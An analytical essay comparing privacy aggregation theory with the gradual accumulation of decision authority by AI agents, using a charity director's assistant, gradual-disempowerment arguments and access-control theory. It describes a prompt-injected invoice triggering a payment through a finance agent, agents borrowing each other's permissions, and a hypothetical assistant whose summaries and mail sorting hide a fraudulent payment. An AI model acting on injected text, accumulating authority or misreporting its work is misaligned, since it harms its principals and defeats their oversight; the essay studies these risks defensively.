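# Aggregation and inference harms in privacy theory as a model for accumulated AI authority

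## Small disclosures, small grants of authority, and what they add up to

In privacy theory, aggregation means combining pieces of data about one person so that together they reveal something no single piece does. The American legal scholar Daniel Solove treats it as a privacy harm separate from collecting or leaking any single fact. A woman gives a pharmacy her loyalty card number, a running app her pace, an employer her date of birth and a map service her Saturday journeys. She would not much mind if a stranger knew any one of these. But a company that holds all four may be able to work out that she is ill, which she has told nobody.

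People can also disclose small facts about themselves when they use AI assistants. Someone who turns down an assistant's suggestion of a run may reveal something about their health, and someone who often asks it to read messages aloud may reveal something about their eyesight. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives both examples and warns that nobody can foresee what later systems will combine with the information that today's systems store. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a user with three agents, one for the calendar, one for financial planning and one for browsing the web. Each holds only the information suited to its job, but if a single company runs all three, the risk comes from combining what they hold.

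A second problem has the same structure but involves decisions instead of facts. A person or organisation lets an AI system take over one minor decision, then another. Each handover saves time and seems to give up almost nothing. Eventually the person or organisation may have little left to decide, without ever having chosen to give up control. Privacy scholars have developed a good deal of theory about the first problem, but how much of it applies to the second is an open question. Little published work compares the two directly, so most applications of privacy theory to AI authority need their own argument.

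### Grants, authority, access and advice

The *principal* is the person or organisation an AI system acts for. A *grant* is a single act by which a principal lets the system take a defined kind of decision or action.

A grant is defined by its terms, which makes it more like a short contract than a switch. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with people who let software operate their online accounts, requires that the account holder can revoke the permission and remains the contracting party, that the software gets no powers she lacked, and that the permission covers one way of using the account, not a general right to the platform. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists further limits that a principal can write in. A grant may hold only in one region or until a set date, require the agreement of several principals, or let the system pass the power on only a fixed number of times. A grant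 is also a standing permission to do a kind of thing, which *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates from the authorization of a particular request, which can still fail on its own details.

A grant may confer *decision authority*, the standing ability to settle a matter so that the result binds others or the principal, or so that they act on it. A principal can delegate work without delegating this authority. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), an operator let AI agents write the code and do much of the technical review, but she kept the decision on what entered production. The agents therefore had most of the labour and very little of the authority. A grant can also confer authority that involves almost no work, such as approving a payment, which takes a second. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin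 and Osindero make a related point when they ask for tighter control over irreversible tasks, such as sending an email or executing a trade, than over reversible ones, such as drafting the email.

*Access* is the ability to read something. An assistant with access to a mailbox may be able to read everything in it without deciding anything. Privacy theory is naturally concerned with access, and most authority requires some of it, but the two can grow separately. A system's skill does not determine how much authority it has either. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design choice. They show one agent, with the same model and tools, working under a user who acts in turn as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.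 How much the user still decides changes from one role to the next.

*Advice* is harder to place. An adviser has no formal authority, since the principal can always say no. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the principal learns the facts, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. The subordinate's proposal therefore goes through with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. To take illustrative figures, if the principal learns the facts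 in one case in five and the subordinate in nine in ten, the subordinate in effect decides 72 percent of the cases, although the principal signs off on all of them. A principal with too much to review has a low *E*, so overload shifts real authority to the subordinate without anyone granting it. The paper is about firms, and extending its result to software is an inference, though a modest one. It requires that the software often has more information about a proposal than the person who signs it, and that its aims are close enough to hers for signing to be worth her while.

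In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) argues that the reassurance that one is "free to ignore it" applies to a single exchange, while reliance develops over many. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds them usually right, stops checking, and a year later follows every turn and could not work out the route alone. In his model, *r* is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each exchange *r* becomes (1 − *d*)*r* + *g*(1 − *r*), where *g* is how much the message builds reliance and *d* is how fast reliance fades. If *g* is 0.05, reliance does not fade and *r* starts at zero, no exchange moves *r* by more than five percentage points, yet *r* reaches 40 percent after ten exchanges and 64 percent after twenty. Oberman calls the formula "deliberately a caricature", and it leaves out people who use advice to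 form better plans of their own. The numbers are therefore not a forecast, but the formula shows that steps too small to notice can take someone from consulting an adviser to obeying one.

Advice counts as decision authority once the principal acts on it without checking it. A list of permissions will not show when this happened, and counting grants can understate how much authority a system holds.

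### A charity director and her assistant

The director of a small charity has an AI assistant. One grant at a time, she lets it:

- (a) sort incoming mail;
- (b) draft replies;
- (c) schedule meetings;
- (d) pay invoices up to $200 from approved suppliers;
- (e) add suppliers to the approved list;
- (f) write the monthly summary of what it has done.

The director is the principal, and each letter is a grant of authority. She considers each grant on its merits when she makes it, and each one relieves her of a chore.

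### Three patterns of accumulation

"It all adds up" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them may be worthless for another. We can write *h*(*S*) for the harm done by a set *S* of disclosures or grants.

In *additive accumulation*, each item does a small, visible harm, and the total harm is the sum of these. Streaming subscriptions work this way. Each costs a few dollars a month, the bank statement lists every charge, and the total is their sum. In symbols, the harm *h*(*S*) from a set of items *S* is the sum of the separate harms *h*(*i*), and every *h*(*i*) is above zero.

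In *threshold accumulation*, the harm *h*(*S*) stays at zero until the total passes some limit, and each item matters only for how much it adds to that total. A lift built for eight people carries eight without trouble but gets stuck with nine, even though the ninth passenger did nothing different from the first.

*Compositional harm* is harm that arises only from a combination of items, not from any one of them. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who confides in a friend. The friend mentions the matter at a dinner, and a guest later repeats it to the person's employer. Each conversation was unremarkable, but together they brought the information to the one place where it could do damage. The paper counts a privacy harm as compositional only if every step was lawful, the harm would not have occurred without each step, and the chain as a whole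 broke the norms (or a legal rule) of the setting in which the person first shared the information, with a real effect on that person. One could fairly object that the friend had already done something slightly wrong at dinner. The paper requires each step to be lawful, while the everyday version of the argument assumes each step is harmless, and a lawful step may still be one that a decent person would have refused to take.

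Taken literally, the definition of compositional harm also covers the overloaded lift, because no single passenger is harmful. But any nine people of ordinary weight will stop the lift, whereas the secret did damage because those particular people passed it on in that order. A hundred other dinner conversations would have added nothing to the harm. The term is more useful if it covers only cases like the secret, where it matters which items are combined.

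The patterns differ most clearly under *item-by-item review*, which means judging each disclosure or grant alone, without regard to what the other party already holds. A reviewer of additive items sees some harm each time and can start refusing when the total reaches a limit. The reviewer sees nothing wrong with individual threshold items, but a running total reveals the problem. A running total doesn't help against compositional harm because it doesn't show which items combine, so a principal who has made forty grants may be safer than one who has made two. KC and colleagues make much the same distinction between cumulative and compositional risk. In their account, a person who looks at one step can find and correct the fault if the risk is cumulative, but would rightly find none if it is compositional. They discuss personal information and do not apply the distinction to decision authority.

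Real cases often combine additive and threshold harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Each disruption adds harm, but the collapse occurs only when a threshold is crossed.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

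*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that small transfers of authority to AI can end in a large loss. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to run, so they have to keep people fed, educated and more or less willing. A government funded by taxes on AI companies instead of workers has less reason to look after workers, much as governments funded by oil revenue can neglect their citizens.

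If AI systems replace people in these roles, both supports weaken. Each replacement makes sense on its own, because the machine is cheaper or better, and firms and states that refuse will tend to lose to those that do not. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Each may do what its instructions specify while the system as a whole drifts away from what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises a similar idea from the International AI Safety Report as "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust, and the decisions then grow too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and holds that people can lose control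 without any AI gaining it.

Critics question the steps from delegating authority to losing it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a chain in which transferred authority erodes human agency, people then lose any realistic way back, and only then does disempowerment become permanent. Each link needs its own evidence, and delegation alone does not establish the last one, since people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios count only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance, conflict and organised opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure in one system spills into the others. This explains why resistance would be hard but does not show that it would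 fail. Jedlička's objection weakens the forecast more than it weakens the mechanism, which is all the comparison with privacy depends on.

The thesis also differs in scale from the charity director's case, since it concerns whole societies and the director is one person with one assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests a way to connect the two. People who work with AI assistants may come to produce work that no longer expresses their own values, and if these teams still outcompete people working alone, the individual losses contribute to the social one. This is a conjecture about competition, and the director's case can be judged without it.

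The thesis is worth comparing with privacy partly because it doesn't specify which pattern of accumulation it assumes. Kulveit and colleagues write of the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts, which sounds additive, but they also list thresholds and tipping points among the questions still to research. Their account of how the economy, culture and the state undermine one another is at least partly compositional. Privacy statutes, court decisions and theorems have dealt with all three patterns, and they give some indication of which remedies suit each.

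A privacy argument carries over to AI authority only if its premises remain true when restated for grants of authority. Similar conclusions are not enough, because small things add up for different reasons in different cases, as with subscriptions, lift passengers and dinner-table confidences. Suppose an argument rests on the fact that nobody can call back a disclosed secret. A principal can revoke a grant, so the argument fails for authority unless part of the loss remains after revocation, as it would for a driver who gives up a navigation system and can no longer find the way alone. An argument that rests only on the failure of item-by-item review to detect combined effects is more promising, because it doesn't depend on the items being data. It still requires an actual set of grants that together do what none of them does alone.

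## Solove's aggregation argument: combined data as a harm of its own

Solove gave privacy law its standard account of how harmless pieces of information can combine into a harm that reviewing each piece would miss. *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) sorts the activities that cause privacy problems into four groups: collecting information, processing it, spreading it, and invading a person's private affairs. Aggregation is the first of the five kinds of processing it lists.

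*A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a summary by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, quotes Solove's remark that "the whole becomes greater than the parts". Solove also argues that people who give up separate pieces of data don't expect anyone to learn what the pieces reveal when combined.

In a 2001 article that he revised for his book *The Digital Person* (2004), Solove compared databases to the court in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, an indifferent bureaucracy that makes decisions about Joseph K. while he has no say and cannot fight back. On that account, the dossier matters because of the power it gives its keeper. The 2006 article treats combining data as a problem in its own right. In *A Feeling of Unease About Privacy Law* (2006), the legal scholar Ann Bartow prefers the Kafka account and complains that most of the harms in the taxonomy amount to unease and self-censorship.

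Solove's taxonomy lists problems, a broader category than harms. In *Privacy Harms* (2022), Citron and Solove define a problem as an undesirable state of affairs and a harm as something that leaves people or society worse off. Aggregation's inclusion in the taxonomy therefore doesn't prove that it harms anyone, and that claim needs a separate argument.

### Aggregation and its neighbours

The other kinds of processing are identification, insecurity, secondary use and exclusion. The woman who gave separate facts to a pharmacy, a running app, an employer and a map service could suffer any of them even if no one combined her data.

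Identification means linking data to a particular person. A company could join a customer's purchases to her journeys under a customer number and never learn her name, which would be a lot of aggregation with little identification. Solove describes a world with much identification but little aggregation, in which people constantly show their papers at checkpoints but few of the checks connect to larger stores of data.

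Insecurity means leaving data open to misuse. If a pharmacy keeps its customer list without a password, its customers are at risk of identity theft before anyone has stolen or merged anything. Secondary use means using data for a purpose unrelated to the one it was given for. An employer might ask for an employee's date of birth to set up a pension and then use that single fact to decide whether to lay her off. Exclusion means shutting people out of their own records. A pharmacy might wrongly list a customer as allergic to penicillin, and neither tell her about the note nor let her correct it.

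Bartow doubts that these categories are distinct. She finds the harms of aggregation and identification impossible to separate, and she points out that identity theft is a form of secondary use as well as a result of insecurity. The harms probably do overlap, but Solove classifies activities, and two activities can cause the same injury but need different remedies. A password would keep thieves away from the pharmacy's list but would not stop the pharmacy from merging that list with the map service's records.

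### The argument in steps

Solove doesn't number his steps, but the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each fact about the person is innocuous, or is already public.
2. Combining the facts reveals something that none of them revealed alone.
3. The person did not expect this when she disclosed them.
4. So combining the facts wrongs her, and this wrong is distinct from any of the disclosures.

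The first premise covers facts that are innocuous but not public, such as a running pace, and facts that may be public but not innocuous, such as an arrest. It is true only of each fact taken alone, because whether a fact is innocuous also depends on what the recipient already knows. Citron and Solove note that a harmless-looking piece of data may supply the key link to other data. If a company already has the woman's purchases, pace and date of birth, her Saturday journeys may reveal her illness, and it would be odd to call them harmless in that company's hands.

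The second premise is true of some combinations of data but false of many others. A date of birth and a running pace together show little more than whether a person is fast for her age. Search histories fit the premise better. Santa Clara University's *Ethical Implications of Data Aggregation* lists what someone could infer from a person's queries, "rightly or wrongly", including medical issues, legal problems and employment status. A wrong inference may do as much damage as a right one, even though it isn't a new fact about the person.

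The third premise depends on what "expect" means. If it means what people actually predict, the wrong shrinks as they get used to companies merging their data, and a company could eliminate it by becoming well known for the practice. The premise makes more sense if it concerns what she could reasonably expect, but that is partly a moral question, not just a description of her state of mind.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a man notices that a colleague has stopped drinking wine, has a medical appointment every month and has turned down a skiing trip. He works out that she is pregnant. Each observation was innocuous, together they revealed something new, and she didn't expect him to work it out. Few people would say he wronged her by noticing, though he might wrong her by telling the whole office. The argument needs another premise to explain why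 a company that combines data does something worse than he did. The difference might be the scale, the permanence of the record or the company's plans for the result.

### The Supreme Court and the rap sheet

One legal source of the argument is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). The case concerned the FBI's "rap sheets", which summarised the arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonment of more than 24 million people. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee, a press organisation, requested the rap sheets of four members of the Medico family. The Pennsylvania Crime Commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through an improper arrangement with a corrupt congressman. The FBI released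 the records of three of the men after they died, but refused to release Charles Medico's.

The journalists wanted only the parts of the rap sheet that were matters of public record. A federal appeals court sided with them, holding that Medico's privacy interest in such information was minimal at best. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It saw "a vast difference" between a computerised summary in one place and records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country. It also read federal statutes as recognising that a compilation can affect privacy by more than "the combined power of the bits of information contained within". In symbols, *h*(*S*) is greater than the sum of the separate harms *h*(*i*). This is a weaker claim than compositional harm, because each arrest record may do some harm by itself.

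The Court had practical evidence that a criminal-history summary differs from the separate records it combines. If the summaries had been freely available, nobody would have needed a freedom-of-information request to get one. Forty-seven of the fifty states also substantially restricted access to the summaries, even though the individual events were matters of public record.

The case supports only part of Solove's argument. A rap sheet lists events already in other records, so it can make that information much easier to find without revealing anything new. Open Rights Group cites the case under aggregation, but quotes the "vast difference" passage under increased accessibility, which Solove treats as a separate problem in the group about spreading information. The Court also objected to releasing the compilation but not to making it, and the FBI could still keep the file and share it with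 the banks, licensing officials and others whom Congress had authorised to see it.

The ruling interprets one exemption in one statute, and the Court had little to weigh against Medico's privacy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) advised federal agencies that the only public interest that now counted was in learning how agencies perform their duties. A private citizen's arrests reveal almost nothing about that. The decision therefore doesn't show that privacy in a compilation would outweigh a strong reason for the public to see it.

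### If the parts are public, is the whole public?

The appeals court's view makes some sense. If anyone may look up each of Medico's arrests, listing them all on one sheet reveals no fact that people weren't already free to learn. It is therefore hard to see how compiling the arrests could wrong Medico if disclosing each one doesn't.

One reply is that a central file makes records much cheaper to collect. Suppose searching twenty courthouses for one person's record costs $1,000, while a copy of a central file costs $5. An employer with 200 applicants would have to spend $200,000 on courthouse searches, and almost certainly wouldn't. The central files would cost $1,000 in total, and the employer might well buy them. Before the central file existed, the applicants had what the Court called "practical obscurity". The records were open to anyone, but hardly anyone would go to the trouble of collecting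 them.

An objector can answer that nobody has a right to keep searches difficult for other people. The state restrictions are a partial response, because they show that many states had chosen to keep the summaries closed while leaving records of the individual events open. But those restrictions were part of American law in the 1980s, and the reply based on the difficulty of searching is weaker where lawmakers have made no such choice.

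Another reply is that people expect their records to stay separate. A man convicted in one county long ago might move to another and build a life there, reasonably assuming that his new neighbours would not search the first county's archives. Because he relied on that separation, he has a better complaint than the difficulty of searching alone would give him. His complaint weakens, however, once everyone knows that central files exist.

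The reply from new knowledge is the best of the three, but it works only where the second premise is true. Even if all the clues had been public, the woman never made her illness public, so the claim that the whole was already public is false in her case. The objector can still say that people are free to draw conclusions from what they are free to know. Some critics also doubt that she has a good claim to conceal the conclusion. Solove's *Understanding Privacy* (2008) quotes Judge Richard Posner, who sees privacy as a power to conceal information that others might use to one's disadvantage. Those others sometimes have a fair claim to the information, as the journalists investigating the Medicos believed they did. The woman loses something when a company works out that she is ill, but whether the company has wronged her depends on what claim it had to that information.

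### Compiling, knowing and using

Suppose a company merges the woman's four records, and nobody opens the file for a month. Then an analyst reads it and learns that she is ill. A month later, a lender buys the analysis and refuses her a loan. People may agree that she has suffered harm by the end and still disagree about when the harm began.

If only the refusal counts, aggregation is one way of causing an unfair refusal rather than a harm of its own, and the law could concentrate on refusals. Bartow leans toward this view when she complains that the taxonomy has "too much doctrine, and not enough dead bodies". She wants privacy scholars to point to concrete injuries, such as identity theft.

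Solove's description of aggregation fits the moment when the analyst reads the file, because it concerns revealing new facts. This can reasonably be counted as a harm, because the woman had told nobody about her illness and now a stranger knows. She can't reverse that, even if the stranger does nothing with the knowledge.

It is harder to show that the unread file harms her. Citron and Solove write that when one company improperly passes data to another, the harm depends on what the second company does with the data, which may be nothing harmful. By their distinction between problems and harms, the merged file is a problem from the start but may not yet be a harm. Counting compiling alone as a harm requires a further argument, such as Solove's earlier one about the power a dossier gives its keeper.

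### Small harms that simply add up

Citron and Solove also use "aggregation" for a different problem, the "aggregation of small harms". In one form, many organisations can each do a little harm to the same person. One unwanted email is a minor inconvenience, but hundreds are a serious distraction. In the other form, one organisation can do a little harm to each of millions of people, so that the total loss to society is large even though each person loses little.

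Both forms are cases of additive accumulation, at least roughly, since every email or violation does some harm of its own. But each harm is too small to be worth a lawsuit, and regulators can't enforce the law alone. Citron and Solove cite one year in which the US Federal Communications Commission had 47,704 complaints under the law on unsolicited calls and faxes but issued only 23 citations. Class actions help by combining many small claims into one large enough to justify the expense. Fixed damages also help, such as the $500 per violation that people can sue for under the same law.

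These remedies work because there are individual losses to add up. If an unwanted call takes ten cents' worth of attention from each of 40 million people, the total loss is $4 million. Adding up losses doesn't help the woman whose four disclosures were each harmless on their own, because the sum is still zero.

The two ideas are easy to confuse, and Citron and Solove come close to doing so. They support their passage on small harms with Solove's remark that "little bits of innocuous data can say a lot in combination". That remark, from his 2013 article on consent, is about how pieces of one person's data can reveal more together than separately. A person can suffer both kinds of harm at once, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

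### A chain in which every step is lawful

In Solove's standard case, one party gathers all the pieces of information. KC and colleagues think the hard cases are those where no single company ever has all the pieces at once. They set aside cases where a company pools data from its own services, because European data-protection law already covers them. Their main example is an invented insurance case, meant to satisfy their three conditions: each step is lawful, each step is necessary, and the result breaks the norms of the setting the information came from.

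X has survived cancer and lives in a country where the law lets survivors keep a past diagnosis from insurers. X tells a chatbot, with its memory feature on, about the fear that the cancer will return. Later, X asks the same chatbot to help fill in an insurance questionnaire. Its draft answers leave out the cancer but mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. X submits the form, and the insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates X as a higher risk. The law has failed to protect X, even though nobody disclosed the diagnosis and the two companies never exchanged data directly.

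Each company could review its own part carefully and find nothing wrong. The chatbot's operator would check whether its stored memories were secure. The insurer would check whether its software was accurate and unbiased, given the answers that applicants submit, but would not ask how X came to write those answers. If X challenged the decision, an inquiry would trace it to X's own words. These separate reviews would have caught a risk that was only the sum of risks in each system, such as weak security in both.

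Some of the steps may not be lawful. The chatbot's operator may have broken the European rule that limits the use of data to its declared purpose, since X mentioned the cancer while looking for support. KC and colleagues answer that the declared purpose is "personalised assistance", which covers help with a form. The insurer may also have broken the law on past diagnoses, if that law covers indirect signs of a diagnosis. They accept that this depends on the law in question, but reply that the insurer would have broken it unknowingly, and that only someone who reconstructed the whole chain would find out. This reply weakens their first condition from requiring that every step be lawful to requiring only that a competent reviewer who looks at one step would find no fault in it.

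Their second condition is more hopeful, because if every step is necessary, stopping any one of them prevents the harm. KC and colleagues point out that the form would have contained no hints about X's health if the chatbot could use its notes only in situations like the one where X had shared them. So someone may have to examine the whole chain to discover the harm but be able to prevent it by changing one step. The example shows that such a chain is possible but not that it is common, and KC and colleagues leave open which combinations do the most serious harm in deployed systems.

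### The premises restated for authority

Solove, the Supreme Court, and KC and colleagues all make their arguments about information. Applying them to decision authority is a further step, which none of them takes. For the aggregation argument to hold for a principal who makes a series of grants to an AI system, the following would have to be true:

1. Each grant, taken alone, is harmless.
2. Some set of the grants lets the system do something that no single grant allows.
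3. The principal did not expect this when she made the grants, and had no good reason to expect it.
4. The combined authority harms or wrongs someone, either by existing or through its use.
5. The harm is more than the sum of small losses from the separate grants.

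## How minor decision rights combine into broad control

The charity director has given her assistant six permissions, few enough to check by hand for dangerous combinations. The assistant can (a) sort mail, (b) draft replies, (c) schedule meetings, (d) pay invoices up to $200 from approved suppliers, (e) add suppliers to the approved list and (f) write the monthly summary. Security researchers have described several of the mechanisms below in company networks, but applying them to her charity is an inference.

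### How the six grants combine

The simplest mechanism is volume. The director accepted a limit of $200 per invoice because she could afford to lose $200. But forty $200 invoices a month come to $8,000, or $96,000 a year, without breaking the terms of grant (d). A supplier who wants $1,000 can also get around the limit by sending five invoices. The total loss is the sum of these payments, all of which appear on the bank statement. It comes from using one grant often, so it can't be seen in a list of grants, but a monthly cap would limit it.

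Grant (d) is fairly safe on its own because the assistant can pay only suppliers on the approved list, but (e) lets it change the list, so an assistant with both can pay anyone. This can go wrong even if the assistant isn't malicious. Suppose a fraudster emails an invoice for $180 from a printing firm that doesn't exist. The assistant files the email as supplier correspondence, adds the firm to the list because its details look complete, and pays. Each of these steps would have been good service if the printer were honest. The harm depends on which grants the assistant holds together. If the director had kept (e) for herself, the invoice would have waited for her, however many other chores she had handed over.

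Together, sorting mail and scheduling meetings amount to deciding who gets a hearing. Suppose a former employee writes to complain about how the charity treats its volunteers. The assistant files her letter as "personnel, not urgent". When she asks for a meeting, it offers her a slot in seven weeks, after the trustees have met. It hasn't refused her anything, and the director doesn't know there was a decision to make. Aghion and Tirole's model describes this effect. By choosing what reaches the director, the assistant makes her less likely to learn the facts for herself, so more of its own proposals go through.

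The assistant also controls the record. The director can correct only the mistakes she hears about, and she hears about most of them from the monthly summary. After the fraud, the summary might say that the assistant paid 41 routine invoices, because they all looked routine to it. A letter from the bank could alert her, but the assistant sorts the mail. The payment goes through and stays hidden only because the assistant holds four grants, (a), (d), (e) and (f). If any one of them were missing, either the money would stay in the account or she would have a good chance of noticing that it was gone. Even without revoking a grant, she could catch the payment by checking the bank account herself once a month.

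Finally, an agent can pass rights to other agents or borrow theirs, which none of the six grants mentions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks permission for an action and asks an agent with permission to do it. The second agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction and complies. People get around office rules the same way, but according to the framework, agents built on language models are especially prone to this because their developers don't generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

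*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to the director's. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has none.

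The usual remedy is to narrow authority each time an agent passes it on. Tomašev and colleagues want agents that delegate part of a task to pass on only the permissions that part requires, and *Overlaying Governance* includes a similar requirement in its rules for chains of agents. This prevents a helper from getting more authority from an agent than that agent had, but the helper can still collect narrow rights from several sources. Suppose the director's assistant may only pay suppliers, the treasurer's assistant may only approve them, and both use the same bookkeeping agent. If both pass on their rights, the bookkeeping agent can approve anyone as a supplier and then pay them, which neither assistant could do alone.

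### Counting the combinations

Six grants of authority form 15 pairs and 63 combinations of any size, counting each grant on its own. Reviewing the grants one at a time covers the six single grants and misses the other 57 combinations. Twenty grants form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations.

The task is easier than these figures suggest. Most combinations are harmless, such as drafting replies and scheduling meetings, and many of the others repeat the same problem. Sixteen of the 63 contain both (d) and (e), and the director would fix all sixteen by taking back either right. Checking pairs is also manageable if she checks each new right when she grants it, since she has to compare a sixth with only five others.

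She would probably miss the hidden payment if she only checked pairs, though, because it needed four grants. She would do better to ask how she would find out if the assistant paid the wrong person. That way she starts from a possible harm and works back to the grants, which may be more practical than searching 63 combinations for harms.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

Computer security has dealt with combined rights for decades. Its best-known rule, least privilege, is that a user or program should hold only the permissions its job requires. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) traces the rule to the 1970s and argues that it is still necessary but no longer enough for AI agents.

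The director has followed the principle of least privilege. An assistant that pays the bills needs to make payments, and one that keeps the supplier list current needs to edit the list. Least privilege compares each permission with the job, so it allows any dangerous combination that the job requires. She could define the job more narrowly, but the principle gives her no reason to.

Separation of duties addresses compositional harm directly by forbidding any single party to hold two rights that are dangerous together. For example, an AI assistant might pay a charity's suppliers while the treasurer approves them. A fraudster would then have to deceive the treasurer as well as the assistant. But someone must first identify which rights are dangerous together.

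Requiring a second approver works only if two parties actually make two decisions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an engineer whose agent took over the engineer's place in an approval process. The process required a second person and formally had one, but that person was no longer making the decision. The taxonomy classes such cases as overextension of delegated authority, in which permissions given for one purpose gradually spread to others. This category includes 44 of 695 incidents. In 28 of the 44, agents with more autonomy carried earlier permissions into later activities. The count comes from a collection of incidents, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often agents cause it.

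The charity's treasurer could fail in the same way. If he approves every supplier the assistant recommends, the assistant has both rights in practice. Giving the approval job to a second AI agent might not help much either, especially if both agents are copies of one system and the same fake invoice deceives them.

### Can a right ever leak?

So far, the director's grants have stayed fixed. The problem is harder when the parties can change who holds which rights. An assistant might have no right to approve suppliers today but be able to gain it through a series of permitted steps.

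In 1976 the computer scientists Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied this problem using a table that lists each party's rights over each object, and a set of rules by which parties can change the table. One rule might let a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it, and another might let a user create a new file or program. They asked whether, from a given starting table, any sequence of permitted changes could ever give a certain party a right that it wasn't meant to have.

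They proved that the question is undecidable in general, which means that no procedure can answer it correctly for every possible table and set of rules. This is because such tables can imitate any computer program, with rules written so that a right leaks exactly when the program stops. A general test for leaks would therefore also determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no test can do this for all programs.

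Parisel summarises the result as showing that the question is hard to decide unless one restricts the system, and some restrictions make it fully decidable. For instance, if nobody can create new parties or objects, the table has a limited number of possible states, and a computer can in principle go through them all. The result doesn't show that any particular arrangement is unsafe or impossible to check. The director's six grants are even easier to check than that example, because none lets the assistant change its own rights. If she allows it to create helper agents and give them rights under various conditions, she moves towards the general case. That is a reason to be more careful with a grant to create or empower other agents than with most other grants, even if its first use is trivial.

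### Parisel's least autonomy

Parisel proposes assessing what each agent could bring about through the agents it can influence, as well as what it is permitted to do itself. The resulting design rule, "least autonomy", is meant for companies that run many agents and supplements least privilege.

The method begins with a map of influence in which each agent is a point. An arrow from one agent to another requires that one can write to a place the other reads, or that the two can exchange messages. Their actions must also reach across enough of the organisation. Parisel measures this reach, the "blast radius", on a tree of departments and resources. Two resources in the same small unit are close together, while two that share only the company as a whole are far apart. Sensitive resources increase the score. The company chooses how high the score must be for an arrow to appear.

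An agent's effective autonomy is everything it may do itself, plus everything that any agent it can directly or indirectly influence may do. If agent A can influence B and B can influence C, then A's effective autonomy includes the actions of all three. In a least-autonomy system, no agent's effective autonomy covers too much of the organisation, the organisation has authorised every link through which one agent influences another, and no pattern of influence defeats a control.

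One such pattern is especially relevant to separation of duties. In Parisel's invented company, one agent requests the release of a resource and another decides whether to release it. The first agent also writes the evidence that the second reads. Each agent scores about 0.22, well below its individual limit of 0.5. The method still flags them because the agent that needs permission can influence the one that gives it.

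The director could create the same pattern by accident. Suppose she moves the right to approve suppliers to a second assistant, which reads the first assistant's notes on each supplier before deciding. Neither assistant now holds both rights, but the first still pays suppliers and writes the notes that determine whom it may pay, so a fraudster who fools the first assistant has probably fooled the second.

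Parisel's method would catch this only if the threshold were low enough. Payments and supplier approvals would probably both belong to finance, so the distance between them would be small. In the invented company, contact within one small finance unit scores about 0.014, far below the threshold of about 0.22, so it produces no arrow. A charity that copied those settings could miss the problem. It could lower the threshold, but it would then have more arrows to examine. If one agent held both rights, no arrow would be needed, because Parisel reports that case separately as a breach of separation of duties.

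The method has other limits, most of which Parisel acknowledges. It is a static screen that examines how a company has set up its permissions, not what the agents do over time. It leaves out the order of actions, conditional approvals and delays in revoking a right. Its sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and data integrity but not financial loss, so it would treat one $200 payment the same as forty.

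Effective autonomy may also overstate what an agent can do, because it assumes the worst case, in which influence over another agent gives access to everything that agent can do. In a company where most agents share files, nearly all of them might be able to reach one another, and the measure would then be little help in deciding which ones to worry about. Parisel says that a warning is a reason to review a configuration, not evidence that anything has gone wrong. He works through one invented company and leaves testing on real ones to future work, so nobody yet knows how many of the measure's warnings would be useful.

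### Rating tasks one at a time

A simpler approach is to match each permission to the stakes of its task. Tomašev and colleagues propose standing permissions for routine tasks that matter little and are easy to undo. An agent might qualify for these through a safety certificate or a good reputation. For high-stakes work in areas such as healthcare, they want permission to last only as long as the task and, where appropriate, require a person's approval.

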